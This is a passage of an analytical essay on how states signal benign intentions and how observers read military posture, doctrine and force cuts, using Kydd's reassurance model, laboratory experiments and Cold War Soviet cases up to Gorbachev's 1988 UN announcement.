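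Much military activity falls between declarations and changes in force structure. Jervis noticed that Kennedy's measures in the Berlin crisis of 1961 were cheap and did little to improve the American military position, and wondered why governments put so much effort into gestures that others should discount. Quek answers that some of these gestures, such as the civil defense program, carried reducible costs that scholars had overlooked. That would make them more than empty signals, though still much easier to stage than a change in an army's structure.

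### Whether arms choices can reassure

The political scientists Andrew Kydd and Charles Glaser argue that a benign state can show that it is benign through its choice of arms. According to Yoder, they and other scholars have proposed that it can cut its forces unilaterally, pass up easy chances to expand, sign arms control agreements, or do without offensive weapons even when these would be the most efficient to buy. Each step limits what the state could take by force, so a state that wants to take something loses more by it than one that only wants to keep what it has.

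The argument depends on several conditions. Observers have to be able to tell offensive forces from defensive ones, which they often cannot do with the leading weapons of their time. An arms control agreement must leave the state sending the signal relatively weaker, since a hostile state would also sign one that left it stronger. And the honest state must be able to show restraint safely. A country with a second enemy on another border may need the forces it would have to give up to reassure the first.

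Even buying only defensive weapons is an imperfect way for a state to show benign intentions. If offense is more efficient, the choice sends a strong signal but may leave the state insecure. If defense is more efficient, a benign state gives up no security by making this choice, but many hostile states will make it too, and only the most aggressive will stand out by buying offensive weapons. Skeptics call this a "Goldilocks problem" and doubt that conditions ever make the signal both safe to send and informative.

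Kydd answers that a benign state can adjust the size of its first step. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out a simple version of his model. Two players meet twice, each time choosing simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. Neither knows whether the other is benign or hostile. For a benign player, mutual cooperation is worth 2, exploiting a cooperative partner 1, mutual defection 0, and cooperating with a partner who defects −1. A hostile player has the same payoffs, except that exploiting a partner is worth 2 and mutual cooperation 1. In the first round, every payoff is multiplied by α, which measures the stakes of the first step. Trust, *t*, is the probability that the other player is benign.

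Suppose that benign players cooperate in the first round and hostile ones do not, so everyone takes early cooperation as proof of good faith. A hostile player who cooperates to appear benign gives up α in the first round, whoever its partner is. With probability *t*, it can then exploit a benign partner in the second round and gain 2. Faking is therefore worthwhile only if α is less than 2*t*.

A benign player who cooperates gains α in the first round and 2 in the second if its partner is benign, and loses α if the partner is hostile. When trust is below one half, cooperating is worthwhile as long as α is less than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). That limit is always higher than 2*t*, so some range of stakes always separates the two types. This range exists because both types lose equally from being exploited, but only the hostile type gains from exploiting others.

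With trust at one third, any first step with stakes between two thirds and twice those of the second round will work. With trust at 10%, the range narrows to between 0.2 and 0.25 times the second-round stakes. A distrusted government would have to find a concession of almost exactly the right size, and it would have to know how far its rival distrusted it. Military forces usually can't be divided that precisely. Kydd's model shows that reassurance is possible in principle, but not that real governments will often manage it.

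### Why reassuring is harder than threatening

Yoder argues that states can usually prove they are willing to fight more easily than they can prove they are benign. Deploying more troops to back up a threat also prepares a state for war, which partly offsets the burden of sending the signal. But a state that withdraws troops to reassure a rival becomes more vulnerable, even if it is sincere. Benign states therefore limit themselves to weak gestures of reassurance, which hostile states can easily copy.

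Tying hands is also less useful for reassurance. Voters may punish a leader who backs down from a threat, but a hawkish public is unlikely to punish one who withdraws a concession to an adversary. Some earlier experiments suggested that leaders are punished for breaking assurances, but Yoder reports that later researchers failed to replicate them. Allies might punish the leader instead, but only if the leader needs them, they can credibly threaten to leave, and they dislike the change of policy. An ally with the same rival may welcome the withdrawal of a concession.

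It can also be unclear which issue a rival's behavior concerns. China's push to control the South China Sea might be about natural resources, national identity, the regional military balance or control of shipping. The United States cares much more about shipping and the military balance than about the resources or China's sense of identity. If China wanted to reassure Washington, it would have reason to offer the more innocent explanation whether or not it was true. Germany did this in the 1930s when it presented its expansion as the reunification of ethnic Germans.

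A state making threats has an incentive to be honest about its priorities, because it wants concessions on the issues it values most. In the 1960s the United States admitted that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more believable. An observer can therefore partly trust what a state says about its priorities during open bargaining, but much less when the state is trying to seem harmless.

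### Why rising states imitate benign ones

A hostile state has the strongest reason to look mild when it expects to be much more powerful in ten years, because early opposition could prevent that growth. In the invented example, 20% of hostile states would pull back, and a large enough power shift can raise that share to 60% or higher. Yoder argues that this is why American observers had so much trouble judging China in the early 2000s. China had shown no significant revisionism, but a China with hostile aims would also have avoided it.

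Unfriendly behavior by a rising state can be misleading too. In the late nineteenth century the United States and Britain had several disputes in the Western Hemisphere, over issues that mattered much more to the United States. As American power grew, these disputes were settled in the United States' favor, and the two countries turned out to have mostly compatible goals on larger questions. British observers who used the disputes to predict later American behavior would have overestimated the threat. A rising state may also contribute little to an international order that it likes, because a stronger state already upholds it.

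A rising state's threats can indicate what it will do later. If it is willing to fight over something today, it will probably be more willing when it is stronger. While it is still weak, it also has extra reason to avoid a war, so it is less likely to bluff.

A declining state can try to make it less attractive for a hostile rising state to pretend to be benign. Yoder describes a policy of limited containment that does not depend on the rising state's behavior. A hostile state would gain less by pretending, since it would face some opposition anyway. The declining state could also withdraw from a region and see what the rising state does with its new freedom. Both policies can reveal information about intentions, but containment also penalizes benign states and may frighten them into arming, while withdrawal gives a hostile state some of what it wants. In formal models, reassurance can still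 carry enough information under shifting power to avert a preventive war between compatible states, but often not enough to end their rivalry.

### Whether people respond as the theory predicts

An action can be good evidence of benign aims without persuading anyone. Yoder and Haynes define the objective credibility of cooperative signals as the share that come from benign senders, and their subjective credibility as their effect on observers' beliefs. To compare the two, they had 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, play Kydd's game for money at Purdue University, producing 8,046 observations. They varied the probability that each player was benign (one third, one half or two thirds) and set the first-round stakes at six levels, from a fifth to twice those of the second round. After the first round, players guessed whether their partner was benign and stated how confident they were.

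The signals worked in the direction that Kydd predicted. Benign players sent less than 60% of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes, but nearly 85% at the highest. Cooperation at higher stakes also increased players' trust more. Second-round cooperation between benign players was most common at intermediate stakes, where cooperating in the first round was risky enough to be informative but not so risky that few tried it.

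The effects were much smaller than the model predicted. Pairs of benign players should always have cooperated in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. With all levels of trust combined, their highest cooperation rate at any level of stakes was just over 40%. Even with high trust, it peaked at 54%. With low trust, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80% of the time at intermediate stakes. Kydd had argued that a suitable signal could overcome any initial level of mistrust, but in the laboratory initial mistrust mattered a great deal.

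Some players were too pessimistic. Benign players defected in the first round 43% of the time in conditions where they should have cooperated. Those who defected also learned less when their partner cooperated, raising their trust by an average of 19 percentage points, compared with 25 for those who had cooperated. The defectors guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for the cooperators. Students playing for a dollar are a poor substitute for a cabinet, and Yoder and Haynes accept that experienced policymakers might follow the model more closely. Still, the game's conditions were unusually favorable to reassurance, since players knew the payoffs and the exact probability that their partner was benign.

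In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) used two survey experiments to study how members of the American public reacted to the 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear program. They found that the people most likely to update their beliefs were those who needed reassurance least, so the signals drove opinion further apart.

Different starting beliefs cannot easily explain this pattern. If everyone had applied the likelihood ratio of 1/4 from the earlier example, someone 90% sure of hostility would have lowered their estimate by 21 percentage points, and someone 10% sure by 7. When suspicious people move less than trusting ones, they are probably treating the signal as weaker evidence. This can be rational, since they may have good reasons to think a hostile government would fake the signal. But if they think this of every possible signal, no signal can test their belief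 that the government is hostile.

Governments also judge signals in groups. In a large experiment that Kertzer describes, groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed them less when new information arrived. If cabinets and intelligence staffs behave similarly, a costly signal may have little effect once they have formed a first impression. The effect may be smaller still because leaders often neglect such signals, as Yarhi-Milo found.

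## Choosing which features of posture and doctrine to read

In July 1988 a panel of the US House of Representatives asked seven intelligence officials and outside experts what would convince them that the Soviet army was turning from attack to defense. Their answers, published in the House Armed Services Committee's *General Secretary Mikhail Gorbachev and the Soviet Military* (1988), had little in common. Phillip Karber, a defense analyst, wanted to see about 13 Soviet divisions, half the force, leave Eastern Europe. The political scientist Jack Snyder would have been convinced by market reforms that ended the military's first claim on resources. Other suggestions included moving supplies to the rear and getting rid of bridging equipment.

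The most useful features, judged by their likelihood ratios, are those that an attacker would need and a defender could do without. Few features clearly meet this standard, because defenders also want to be able to counterattack.

### What an advancing army needs

Infantry with antitank weapons can hold a line, but an army that wants to break through one and drive deep behind it needs concentrated armor. The mix of units is therefore more informative than the size of the force. The Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *Assessing the Future of the Soviet Military* reproduces part of an American intelligence assessment from April 1990, which compared two kinds of reorganized Soviet division. The new motorized rifle divisions suited defense and were not organized for large-scale attacks. The new tank divisions were better at holding ground than the old ones but kept "substantial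 offensive punch". Tank divisions can also serve a defensive purpose, because a defender needs an armored reserve to throw back a breakthrough. Giving up tanks is ambiguous too. The House panel warned that it might only mean Soviet planners had come to value readiness or advanced technology more.

An advancing army also has to cross rivers after the defender has blown up the bridges. It needs portable bridges, trained crews, and often airborne or assault troops to seize the far bank. In 1988 US Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci called the Soviet emphasis on forward-based bridging equipment inconsistent with a defensive doctrine, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Of MiGs and Plowshares*. But defenders also need bridging equipment, to get their reserves across rivers when bridges have been bombed. The equipment is more suspicious when the units nearest the border hold it, and when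 they have more than they would need for the rivers behind them.

Tanks that drive hundreds of kilometers burn far more fuel than tanks that wait in prepared positions, so large fuel stocks near the border suggest plans for a long advance. So do pipeline sections that engineers can lay behind moving columns. But a defender who expects the enemy to bomb the railways also has reason to keep supplies close to the troops, though stocks just behind the border may fall to an invader in the first days. It is also hard to find out what the depots contain. The CIA's *Soviet Concepts for Initial Military Operations Against NATO in Central Europe* (1977) estimated that depots of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, could hold 20 to 40 days of fuel and ammunition for the 58 divisions that would open an offensive. The analysts put little trust in the figure because they knew a few depots held far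 less than their capacity.

Troops based close to a border can attack with less preparation, but a country with little land to spare also has to defend itself at the border. NATO kept its forces well forward in West Germany because the West Germans would not accept a plan that began by abandoning their eastern towns. In October 2025, the Cato Institute published a proposal for a European-led NATO to adopt defense in depth, with forces placed in layers behind the border. Russia would have less reason to fear this layout, but the frontline states might have to let an invader hold some of their territory for a time. Troops may also be stationed somewhere for reasons unrelated to the rival observing them. The Soviet Union stationed five divisions in Czechoslovakia after invading in 1968 to stop its government's reforms. These divisions strengthened the Warsaw Pact's position against NATO, although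 Moscow had sent them to control an ally.

Mobile air defense matters because moving columns soon leave the cover of fixed missile sites. In October 1973 Egypt's army crossed the Suez Canal and held a strip on the far side, mostly under the protection of missile batteries near the canal. When it advanced beyond that protection on October 14, it lost heavily. An observer who had noticed how much Egypt relied on fixed batteries could have inferred that it was planning a short advance. Large numbers of mobile launchers are weaker evidence of a plan for a long advance, because defenders want them too. Fixed sites are easy to find and destroy, which is why Ukraine has had to keep its launchers moving since 2022.

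Units that already have all their soldiers can fight without first calling up reservists. The CIA (1982) counted all 30 Soviet tank and motorized rifle divisions stationed in Eastern Europe as full-strength, but a state that fears a surprise attack would also keep its forward units full. Manning percentages can also mislead. Karber told the House panel that Soviet forces were down to about 80% of wartime strength, from 90% or more in the 1970s, which could have signaled a more defensive strategy. Other witnesses replied that the number of soldiers in Europe had not fallen. The army had added equipment and support units, which increased the number of wartime posts, so the same soldiers filled a smaller share of them.

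Training is harder to explain away, because time spent practicing one operation can't be spent on others, and an army performs badly at operations it has not practiced. Until the early 1960s, three-quarters of Pact training was in defensive operations. Moscow then ordered its allies to concentrate on offensive tactics. By 1988 the defensive share had risen again, to nearly half by Karber's estimate, but in one recent exercise half of the Pact's front defended while the other half tried to encircle the enemy. The House panel found such mixtures ambiguous, and NATO's exercises had long combined attack and defense too. Training is a clear sign of intentions only at the extremes, where an army that never practices defense probably means to strike first and one that practices almost nothing else, like Switzerland's, probably does not.

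A deep offensive needs nearly all of these features at once, so one missing feature can be more informative than several that are present. An army with thousands of tanks but no bridging or mobile air defense cannot go far, and a state planning a long advance would be unlikely to leave that gap for years.

Observers should also avoid counting the same evidence several times. Suppose that tanks, bridging and forward fuel stocks each have a likelihood ratio of 2. If they were independent, together they would multiply the odds of hostility by 8. But a rival may have bought all three because it decided, for whatever reason, that it had to be able to counterattack. The bridging and fuel would then follow from the same decision as the tanks, and the odds should only about double.

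### How analysts read doctrine

Doctrine shows what officers have learned to do with their equipment. The most trustworthy sources on it are usually those written for readers whom the state would harm itself by misleading. Public statements are mostly weak evidence, because a state loses little by making false ones.

Textbooks and military journals are better, because a state's own officers learn from them. The Soviet General Staff had a restricted journal, *Military Thought*, which began a series on nuclear weapons within months of Stalin's death in 1953. In 1962 a group under Marshal V. D. Sokolovskiy published *Military Strategy*, an unclassified account of how the Soviet Union expected to fight a nuclear war. William Scott, a former American air attaché in Moscow, describes both in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the USSR’s “Defensive” Doctrine* (1988). An article may give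 only one colonel's side of an unsettled argument, so analysts look for ideas that later appear in manuals and exercises.

Manuals tell officers what to do, so a state that put false instructions in them would train its own army badly. Intelligence services get restricted manuals from spies, defectors and captured units. Manuals can be out of date, though. The political scientist Steven Meyer told the House panel that the Soviet army tested new methods in interior districts first, then took many years to rewrite its manuals and adopt the methods across all its forces.

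A rival's war plans come closest to describing what its forces would do, but even genuine plans may not change a reader's mind. East German spies obtained several NATO war plans, including the 1981 plan of the US Army's V Corps in West Germany. According to the Wilson Center's *East German Spying Reveals NATO War Plans*, the Stasi, East Germany's security service, recognized that NATO's concept was defensive. East German and Soviet leaders nevertheless assumed, even in private, that this concept was cover for a possible surprise nuclear strike. Their suspicion had some basis, because a plan for one army corps cannot rule out a nuclear attack launched from elsewhere. But the Wilson Center attributes the assumption more to ideology than to practical considerations.

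An intelligence service without access to a rival's war plans can study its command exercises, in which headquarters staffs rehearse a war with few or no troops in the field. Wilson Center research on the Warsaw Pact's plans for northern Germany and the Baltic coast describes how staffs used these exercises to test current plans, which makes the exercises good evidence of what the plans contained.

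### A doctrine with two sides

Soviet officials used "doctrine" more broadly than Western armies did, to mean the Communist Party's whole military policy. Its political side covered what the state would fight for, and its military-technical side covered how to prepare the forces and conduct a war.

The official label for this doctrine changed while the methods stayed much the same. Scott found that the Soviet *Officer's Handbook* of 1971 and a book from the Academy of Sciences both called it "offensive in character". After the party congress of 1981, a new edition of the Academy's book called it defensive. A 1986 textbook still stressed offensive operations, which seemed to contradict the new label, but a book for officers explained a year later that only the political side of the doctrine was defensive.

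In Soviet theory a socialist state fought only just wars, and just wars were defensive by definition. Scott pointed out that by this reasoning even the attack on Finland in 1939 and the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 were not offensive. Because the label "defensive" would fit any war the Soviet Union chose to fight, it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not help distinguish aggressive intentions from defensive ones.

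The military-technical side of Warsaw Pact doctrine showed how the alliance planned to fight. Heuser (1993), in *Warsaw Pact Military Doctrines in the 70s and 80s*, used East German and Pact archives to show that the alliance had rehearsed an offensive meant to reach the English Channel in a few days. Its exercises came to include defensive strategies only gradually under Gorbachev, and against East German opposition.

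These findings support Scott's distrust of the word "defensive", but they do not prove that the Soviet Union had aggressive aims. Dmitri Yazov, who became Soviet defense minister in 1987, wrote that "it is impossible to rout an aggressor with defense alone". Many NATO officers would have agreed, and the House panel observed that NATO's forces reflected the belief that the best defense is a good offense.

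### The CIA's study of how the Soviet Union would open a war

Until the mid-1970s American intelligence agencies expected the Pact to assemble 85 to 90 divisions before attacking in Central Europe, which would take up to 30 days. In February 1977 the CIA reported that its analysts had studied Soviet exercises and classified military writings and no longer thought so. They concluded that Soviet planners now considered the 58 divisions already in East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia, 27 Soviet and 31 East European, strong enough to begin a general offensive. Another 28 divisions from the western Soviet Union would join after the fighting started. The plan was to destroy NATO's forces in the region and overrun West Germany, the Low Countries and Denmark in about two weeks.

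Several features of the Pact's posture fitted this plan. By the mid-1960s, Poland and Czechoslovakia had organized their armies for offensive operations, after the change in training. The Soviet force in Czechoslovakia had added the equivalent of an army close to NATO. Soviet planners had once expected to bring forward as many as 900 aircraft before the first air assault, but newer planes that could fly farther and carry more made this less necessary.

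The analysts wrote that they lacked the evidence to say whether Soviet leaders expected an attack or intended to launch one, even though all this could suggest that the Soviet Union meant to conquer Western Europe. They had found no plan for an unprovoked attack, and their evidence came from military sources who dealt with operations, not with the political decision to go to war.

A frightened Soviet leadership would have had many of the same reasons to plan an early offensive as a greedy one. The analysts thought Soviet leaders probably feared that a slow buildup would provoke NATO to strike first or to mobilize in turn. Even the older plan to reinforce before fighting had come partly from fear. Soviet planners had studied a 1960 NATO exercise and expected a war to begin with massive nuclear strikes, which would destroy or delay any troops still on the road. Once NATO adopted a strategy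 that postponed the use of nuclear weapons, reinforcements could more safely come later. Raymond Garthoff, in the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, criticizes American analysts for rarely recognizing that Soviet forces and strategy might be partly reactions to American actions, though the 1977 study was better than most on this point.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90% of greedy leaderships in the Soviet position would have planned an early offensive, and 80% of frightened ones. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.1, and an observer who began with a 50% belief that the leadership was greedy would move to 53% after learning of the plan.

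Soviet exercise scripts add little to this. In one from April 1973, NATO attacked and the Pact launched its counteroffensive within an hour. In another, from February 1974, the Pact struck first in Central Europe, but only after NATO had mobilized in Germany and invaded Bulgaria from Turkey. A government planning aggression would probably have written similar scripts, since it would not want to reveal its aims to its allies' staff officers.

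Two other findings count slightly against aggressive aims. More than half of the attacking force would have needed reservists before it could attack, which is odd for a state planning to attack without warning, though not for one planning to manufacture a crisis beforehand. The analysts also found no sign of plans for limited attacks, such as seizing a single city, which an opportunistic state might well have wanted to have ready.

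The study was much more useful for predicting how Soviet leaders would behave in a crisis. Their doctrine called for attacking as early as possible if they believed war was inevitable. NATO therefore had good reason to avoid looking as if it had already decided to fight.

### Whether forces can be sorted into offensive and defensive

Offensive realists, who hold that states can never be sure of one another's intentions and so seek as much power as they can get, think observers can learn little about a state's aims from its posture. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, gives two of their reasons: an aggressor can deliberately adopt a harmless-looking posture, and a state can use forces it built for defense to attack.

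Governments also disagree about what to count, and the Warsaw Pact and NATO each chose the categories in which the other looked stronger. In January 1989 the Pact published figures showing that the two alliances were about equal in non-nuclear arms. Its count included naval forces, as well as American units with missions outside Europe. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data* reported that American and NATO officials accused the Pact of hiding a large superiority in tanks, artillery and other "offensive" weapons.

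The political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann replied to this kind of objection in 1998 that analysts should judge whether a whole force could perform a particular mission against a particular opponent in particular terrain, and at what cost. Landing ships are important for attacking an island but of little use against a landlocked neighbor. A bridging regiment adds much more to an army that faces three wide rivers than to one that faces a plain.

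An analyst can apply this by comparing two missions. Suppose a rival says it wants only to be able to retake a border strip 30 kilometers deep, and the observer fears an advance of 300 kilometers to the capital. Both missions need tanks and artillery. The longer advance also needs perhaps ten times as much fuel, bridges for every river on the way, air defense that can keep up, and enough troops to guard the road behind. The useful evidence is whatever the rival has that the short mission would not require.

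This answers the point about dual-use weapons fairly well and partly answers the point about conversion. A tank can turn from defense to attack in an afternoon, but an army that lacks bridging crews and fuel trucks needs months or years to acquire them. Deception is still possible, but a state that leaves out an essential capability in order to look harmless really is less able to attack until it acquires that capability.

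The method fails when a peaceful state believes it needs the long mission too. Snyder described to the House panel a form of non-offensive defense, a force that can resist invasion but not carry one out. Each side would rely on fortifications, have too little armor and heavy artillery to break through the other's, and use its air force mainly for air defense. Karber doubted that a defensive force design existed, because battles depend on how decisively an attacker uses what it has. Soviet commanders didn't want such a force anyway, since their idea of defending the country included a large counteroffensive. A frightened Soviet Union and a greedy one would both have wanted an army that could reach the Rhine, so NATO could learn little from that army about which one it faced.

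Blagden takes a position between the two camps. He thinks the balance between offense and defense affects whether a state that already has reasons to attack will decide it can succeed, but he doubts that posture reliably signals benign intentions. His doubt seems right for Central Europe in the 1970s but too pessimistic where geography or technology lets a peaceful state do without the forces an aggressor needs. For example, a peaceful neighbor of an island doesn't need a large landing fleet.

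### Rating the features

The ratings below are rough judgments for a land war between large conventional armies. The rating for faking is based on how much a state planning a deep offensive would lose by making the feature look defensive.

| Feature | Visibility | Cost of faking | Power to discriminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mix of units** | High: large formations are hard to hide | High: tank divisions take years to rebuild | Medium: defenders also need armored reserves |
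| **Bridging and assault equipment** | Medium: storage sheds conceal it, but crews train outdoors | Medium: equipment can wait in the rear, but crews still have to practice | Medium to high: attackers need more of it near the border |
| **Forward fuel and ammunition** | Medium: depots are visible, but their contents often are not | Medium: supplies can stay in the rear until shortly before an attack | Medium to high: a long advance needs much more fuel than a local counterattack |
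| **Basing distance** | High: barracks are large and fixed | Low if the old barracks remain, higher if the state demolishes them | Medium: small countries and garrisons in allied states also explain forward bases |
| **Mobile air defense** | Medium: launchers move and hide, but appear in exercises | High: columns would advance without cover | Low when present, because mobility also helps defenders survive; higher when absent |
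| **Manning levels** | Low: percentages depend on personnel records | Low: reservists can fill most units within days | Medium for an attack without warning, low for long-run aims |
| **Training** | Medium: large field exercises are visible, but staff exercises are not | High: troops do badly at what they have not practiced | Low for mixed training, high at the extremes |
| **Published doctrine** | High: governments want people to read it | Almost none: changing a label is free | Almost none |
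| **Restricted journals and manuals** | Low: they usually require spies or defectors | High: false instructions would mislead the state's own officers | High for methods, low for aims |
| **War plans** | Very low: few people ever see them | High: commanders need plans they can carry out | High for conduct in a crisis; low for aims, unless they call for an unprovoked attack |

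## Judging a change of posture: the Soviet turn to defensive sufficiency

Five months after the House panel's hearing, Mikhail Gorbachev promised several of the things its witnesses had asked for. On December 7, 1988, he told the United Nations General Assembly that the Soviet Union would withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, bring home the units that specialized in crossing rivers under fire, and restructure the remaining divisions for defense. Western analysts had to judge whether the Soviet Union had changed its aims or had merely run short of money. Gorbachev had given figures and a deadline, so they could at least check whether he kept his promises.

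### A defense that could not attack

Much of the thinking behind the promise came from Western Europe. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers in West Germany and Denmark looked for a way to defend West Germany that would neither threaten the Soviet Union nor depend on the early use of nuclear weapons. Horst Afheldt, a West German peace researcher, proposed replacing most of NATO's tank divisions with thousands of small groups of light infantry spread across the country. Each group would know its own area and fight from prepared positions with antitank missiles and mines, supported by short-range rockets from the rear. Other researchers added a belt of barriers along the border. Such a force could not invade East Germany, because it would lack the armor, long-range aircraft and supply columns for an advance. It would also offer few large targets for Soviet nuclear weapons.

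The Danish scholar Anders Boserup expressed the goal of this non-offensive defense as a pair of conditions for two rivals, A and B:

*A's defense > B's offense, and B's defense > A's offense*

The conditions do not require the two sides to have equal forces. Either side can also make progress toward them alone, since a state that trades tanks for antitank missiles strengthens its own defense and makes it easier for its rival to defend itself.

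Most NATO officers disliked the idea. A defender without armor could not retake a town it had lost, so an attacker could stop after a short advance and keep the ground it had taken. Thinly spread infantry is also weak wherever the attacker concentrates. If 1,000 missile teams cover a 500-kilometer front evenly, an army that attacks along 20 kilometers of it meets only 40 of them at first, and the others cannot get there in time on foot.

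Advocates replied that the attacker would keep meeting new teams across the country, and that rockets could concentrate their fire without anyone having to move. A West German study group led by Lutz Unterseher accepted more of the criticism. It wanted a "web" of static infantry and a smaller number of armored units, the "spiders", that would rely on the web for supplies and information. The spiders could counterattack inside West Germany but would lose much of their strength outside it. This design answers the complaint about lost towns fairly well, but it makes the force harder for a rival to read, because the rival has to work out whether the armor depends on depots at home.

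### How the idea reached Moscow

Gorbachev did not hold these views when he came to power in March 1985. In *The Fate of the Soviet Bloc's Military Alliance*, Mark Kramer uses Soviet archives to show that for more than a year afterward Gorbachev largely continued his predecessors' policy toward the Warsaw Pact. He called for tighter unity, praised the military parity the Pact had reached with NATO, and insisted on extending the alliance for 30 years, although some East European officials wanted a much shorter period.

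Soviet civilian analysts were meanwhile meeting the West European advocates at Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs discussed arms control. One was Andrei Kokoshin, a deputy director of the Soviet institute that studied the United States and Canada. In 1987 he and Valentin Larionov, a retired general, published a study of the Battle of Kursk. The Red Army outnumbered the Germans there in July 1943 but chose to wait behind deep belts of mines and antitank guns, wear down the German armored attack, and then strike back.

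Kokoshin and Larionov used Kursk, one of the Red Army's most celebrated victories, to argue for defense. The example was awkward because the counteroffensive that followed carried Soviet troops to the Dnieper, hundreds of kilometers to the west, within a few months. In 1988 they distinguished four postures that the two alliances might adopt. In the first, both sides prepare to attack immediately. In the second, both defend first and then launch a full counteroffensive, as at Kursk. In the third, they limit themselves to driving an invader back to the border. In the fourth, the only one that comes close to non-offensive defense, they keep forces that can counterattack only locally.

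At a meeting in Berlin in May 1987, the Warsaw Pact declared that its military doctrine was "strictly defensive". The phrase, quoted in *Western Threat Perception and the Military Doctrine of the Warsaw Treaty Organization*, started a public debate in both blocs. In *Letter, Fritz Streletz to Comrade Erich Honecker* (1987), written a week before the meeting, a senior East German general listed the commitments in the new doctrine. The Pact would never start a war or use nuclear weapons first, and it had no territorial claims on anyone. It could have made these pledges just as easily if it had not meant them.

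The communiqué from the meeting, which an East German diplomat forwarded to the United Nations in *Letter dated 29 May 1987 from the Permanent Representative* (Ott 1987), had more useful passages. In them, the Pact's leaders accepted that the two alliances had different kinds of forces, proposed that whichever side was ahead in a category should make the cuts, and accepted inspections on the ground. Since the Pact was well ahead in tanks, NATO could test this offer by asking for a treaty with equal limits.

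Soviet officers and civilians disagreed about what "sufficiency" meant. Gorbachev and other party officials generally defined it as enough power "to repel aggression, but insufficient to conduct offensive operations". Some civilian analysts concluded that the Soviet Union did not have to match NATO weapon for weapon and could make cuts alone. The General Staff, which planned Soviet military operations, held that NATO's forces determined how much was sufficient, so both sides would have to cut together. Several senior officers also objected that defense can stop an enemy from winning but cannot defeat it.

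The dispute was largely about how far a counteroffensive should go, and therefore how much fuel, bridging and armor the army could keep. Hines and Mahoney (1991), in *Defense and Counteroffensive Under the New Soviet Military Doctrine*, studied how Soviet concepts for a war in Europe changed between 1987 and 1989, and found that Soviet theorists were vague on this point. Stoecker (1988), in *Eastern Europe's northern tier and proposed changes in Warsaw Pact military doctrine*, speculated that Polish, Czechoslovak and East German officers might dislike the new doctrine because they worried about defending their homelands. The East German opposition that Heuser found fits this guess.

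Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, retired as Gorbachev announced the cuts. A Soviet spokesman said Akhromeyev was retiring because of his health and denied any connection to the cuts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Serious Move on Military Gridlock*.

### What Gorbachev chose to cut

*Address by Mikhail Gorbachev at the UN General Assembly Session (Excerpts)* (1988) announces that the Soviet Union will cut its armed forces by 500,000 people within two years, whatever happens in negotiations with the West. Six tank divisions will leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband by 1991. Soviet forces in those countries will shrink by 50,000 people and 5,000 tanks, and will give up their assault-landing and assault river-crossing units. The remaining divisions will lose many of their tanks and become "unambiguously defensive". Gorbachev also promises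 to remove 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems and 800 combat aircraft from the whole area between Eastern Europe and the Ural Mountains.

American intelligence agencies later compared the promised withdrawals with the Soviet forces in Eastern Europe. The promised tank withdrawals included 300 tanks that Moscow added when it extended the plan to Poland.

| **Soviet forces in Eastern Europe** | **Before the cuts** | **To be withdrawn** | **Share** |
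|---|---|---|---|
| Troops | 600,000 | 50,000 | 8% |
| Combat aircraft | 1,600 | 320 | 20% |
| Tank and motorized rifle divisions | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| Tanks | 10,600 | 5,300 | 50% |
| Air assault units | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| Assault river-crossing units | 7 | 7 | 100% |

The cuts were deepest in the forces that an attacker needed most. The reduction of half a million troops was the most newsworthy figure, but a government that still planned to attack could have achieved it by discharging construction workers and clerks, then recalling them as reservists before a war. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* raised this possibility at the time. It also raised the questions of whether Moscow would withdraw the divisions from Czechoslovakia and Hungary or from the stronger Soviet force in East Germany, and whether it would destroy the tanks or only move them farther back.

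Assault-crossing units are less ambiguous than ordinary bridging equipment, because a defender seldom has to seize the far bank of a river under fire. The Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts* described the promise to remove the assault units as perhaps the most important part of the speech, because NATO saw them as particularly offensive forces.

An observer might think there is an even chance that Soviet leaders have kept their plans for an offensive war and only want to save money. Leaders would be very likely to cut 500,000 troops whether they had dropped the plans or kept them, so this part of the speech should barely change the observer's estimate. But 70% of leaderships that had dropped the plans might also pull back half their forward tanks and all their assault-crossing units, compared with 30% of those that had kept them. The probability that the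 plans survive would then fall from 50% to 30%. These percentages are invented, and the real ones depend on how easily the units could return. Gorbachev promised to disband the tank divisions, but only to withdraw the crossing units.

### How American analysts read the cuts

Gorbachev's speech surprised American officials, and the incoming Bush administration was reluctant to reciprocate even partly, according to the National Security Archive (2018), a research group that publishes declassified documents. Ronald Reagan had already decided, partly from personal trust in Gorbachev, that Soviet aims had changed, but George H. W. Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, was not convinced. Scowcroft worried that Moscow might persuade the United States to disarm while keeping its own military structure intact, as the CIA historian Benjamin Fischer recounts in *At Cold War's End*.

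The intelligence agencies gave their first full answer in a National Intelligence Estimate, the CIA's *Trends and Developments in Warsaw Pact Theater Forces and Doctrine* (1989), which drew on information up to early March. They expected the biggest changes in Soviet non-nuclear forces since Nikita Khrushchev's deep cuts around 1960, and thought it highly unlikely that the ground forces would start growing again before the end of the century. But they were quite uncertain whether Gorbachev's military policies would last. Soviet defense spending had grown by about 3% a year since 1985, and they had not yet seen him slow any major weapons program. They also thought the Soviet military would still prefer to fight a war by attacking.

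The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, dissented. He thought the main purpose of "reasonable sufficiency" was to prepare the ground for arms proposals and weaken Western support for modernizing NATO. He expected that if Gorbachev had not achieved his minimum goals by the mid-1990s, the Soviet Union would most likely return to its old way of building forces, despite the enormous expense.

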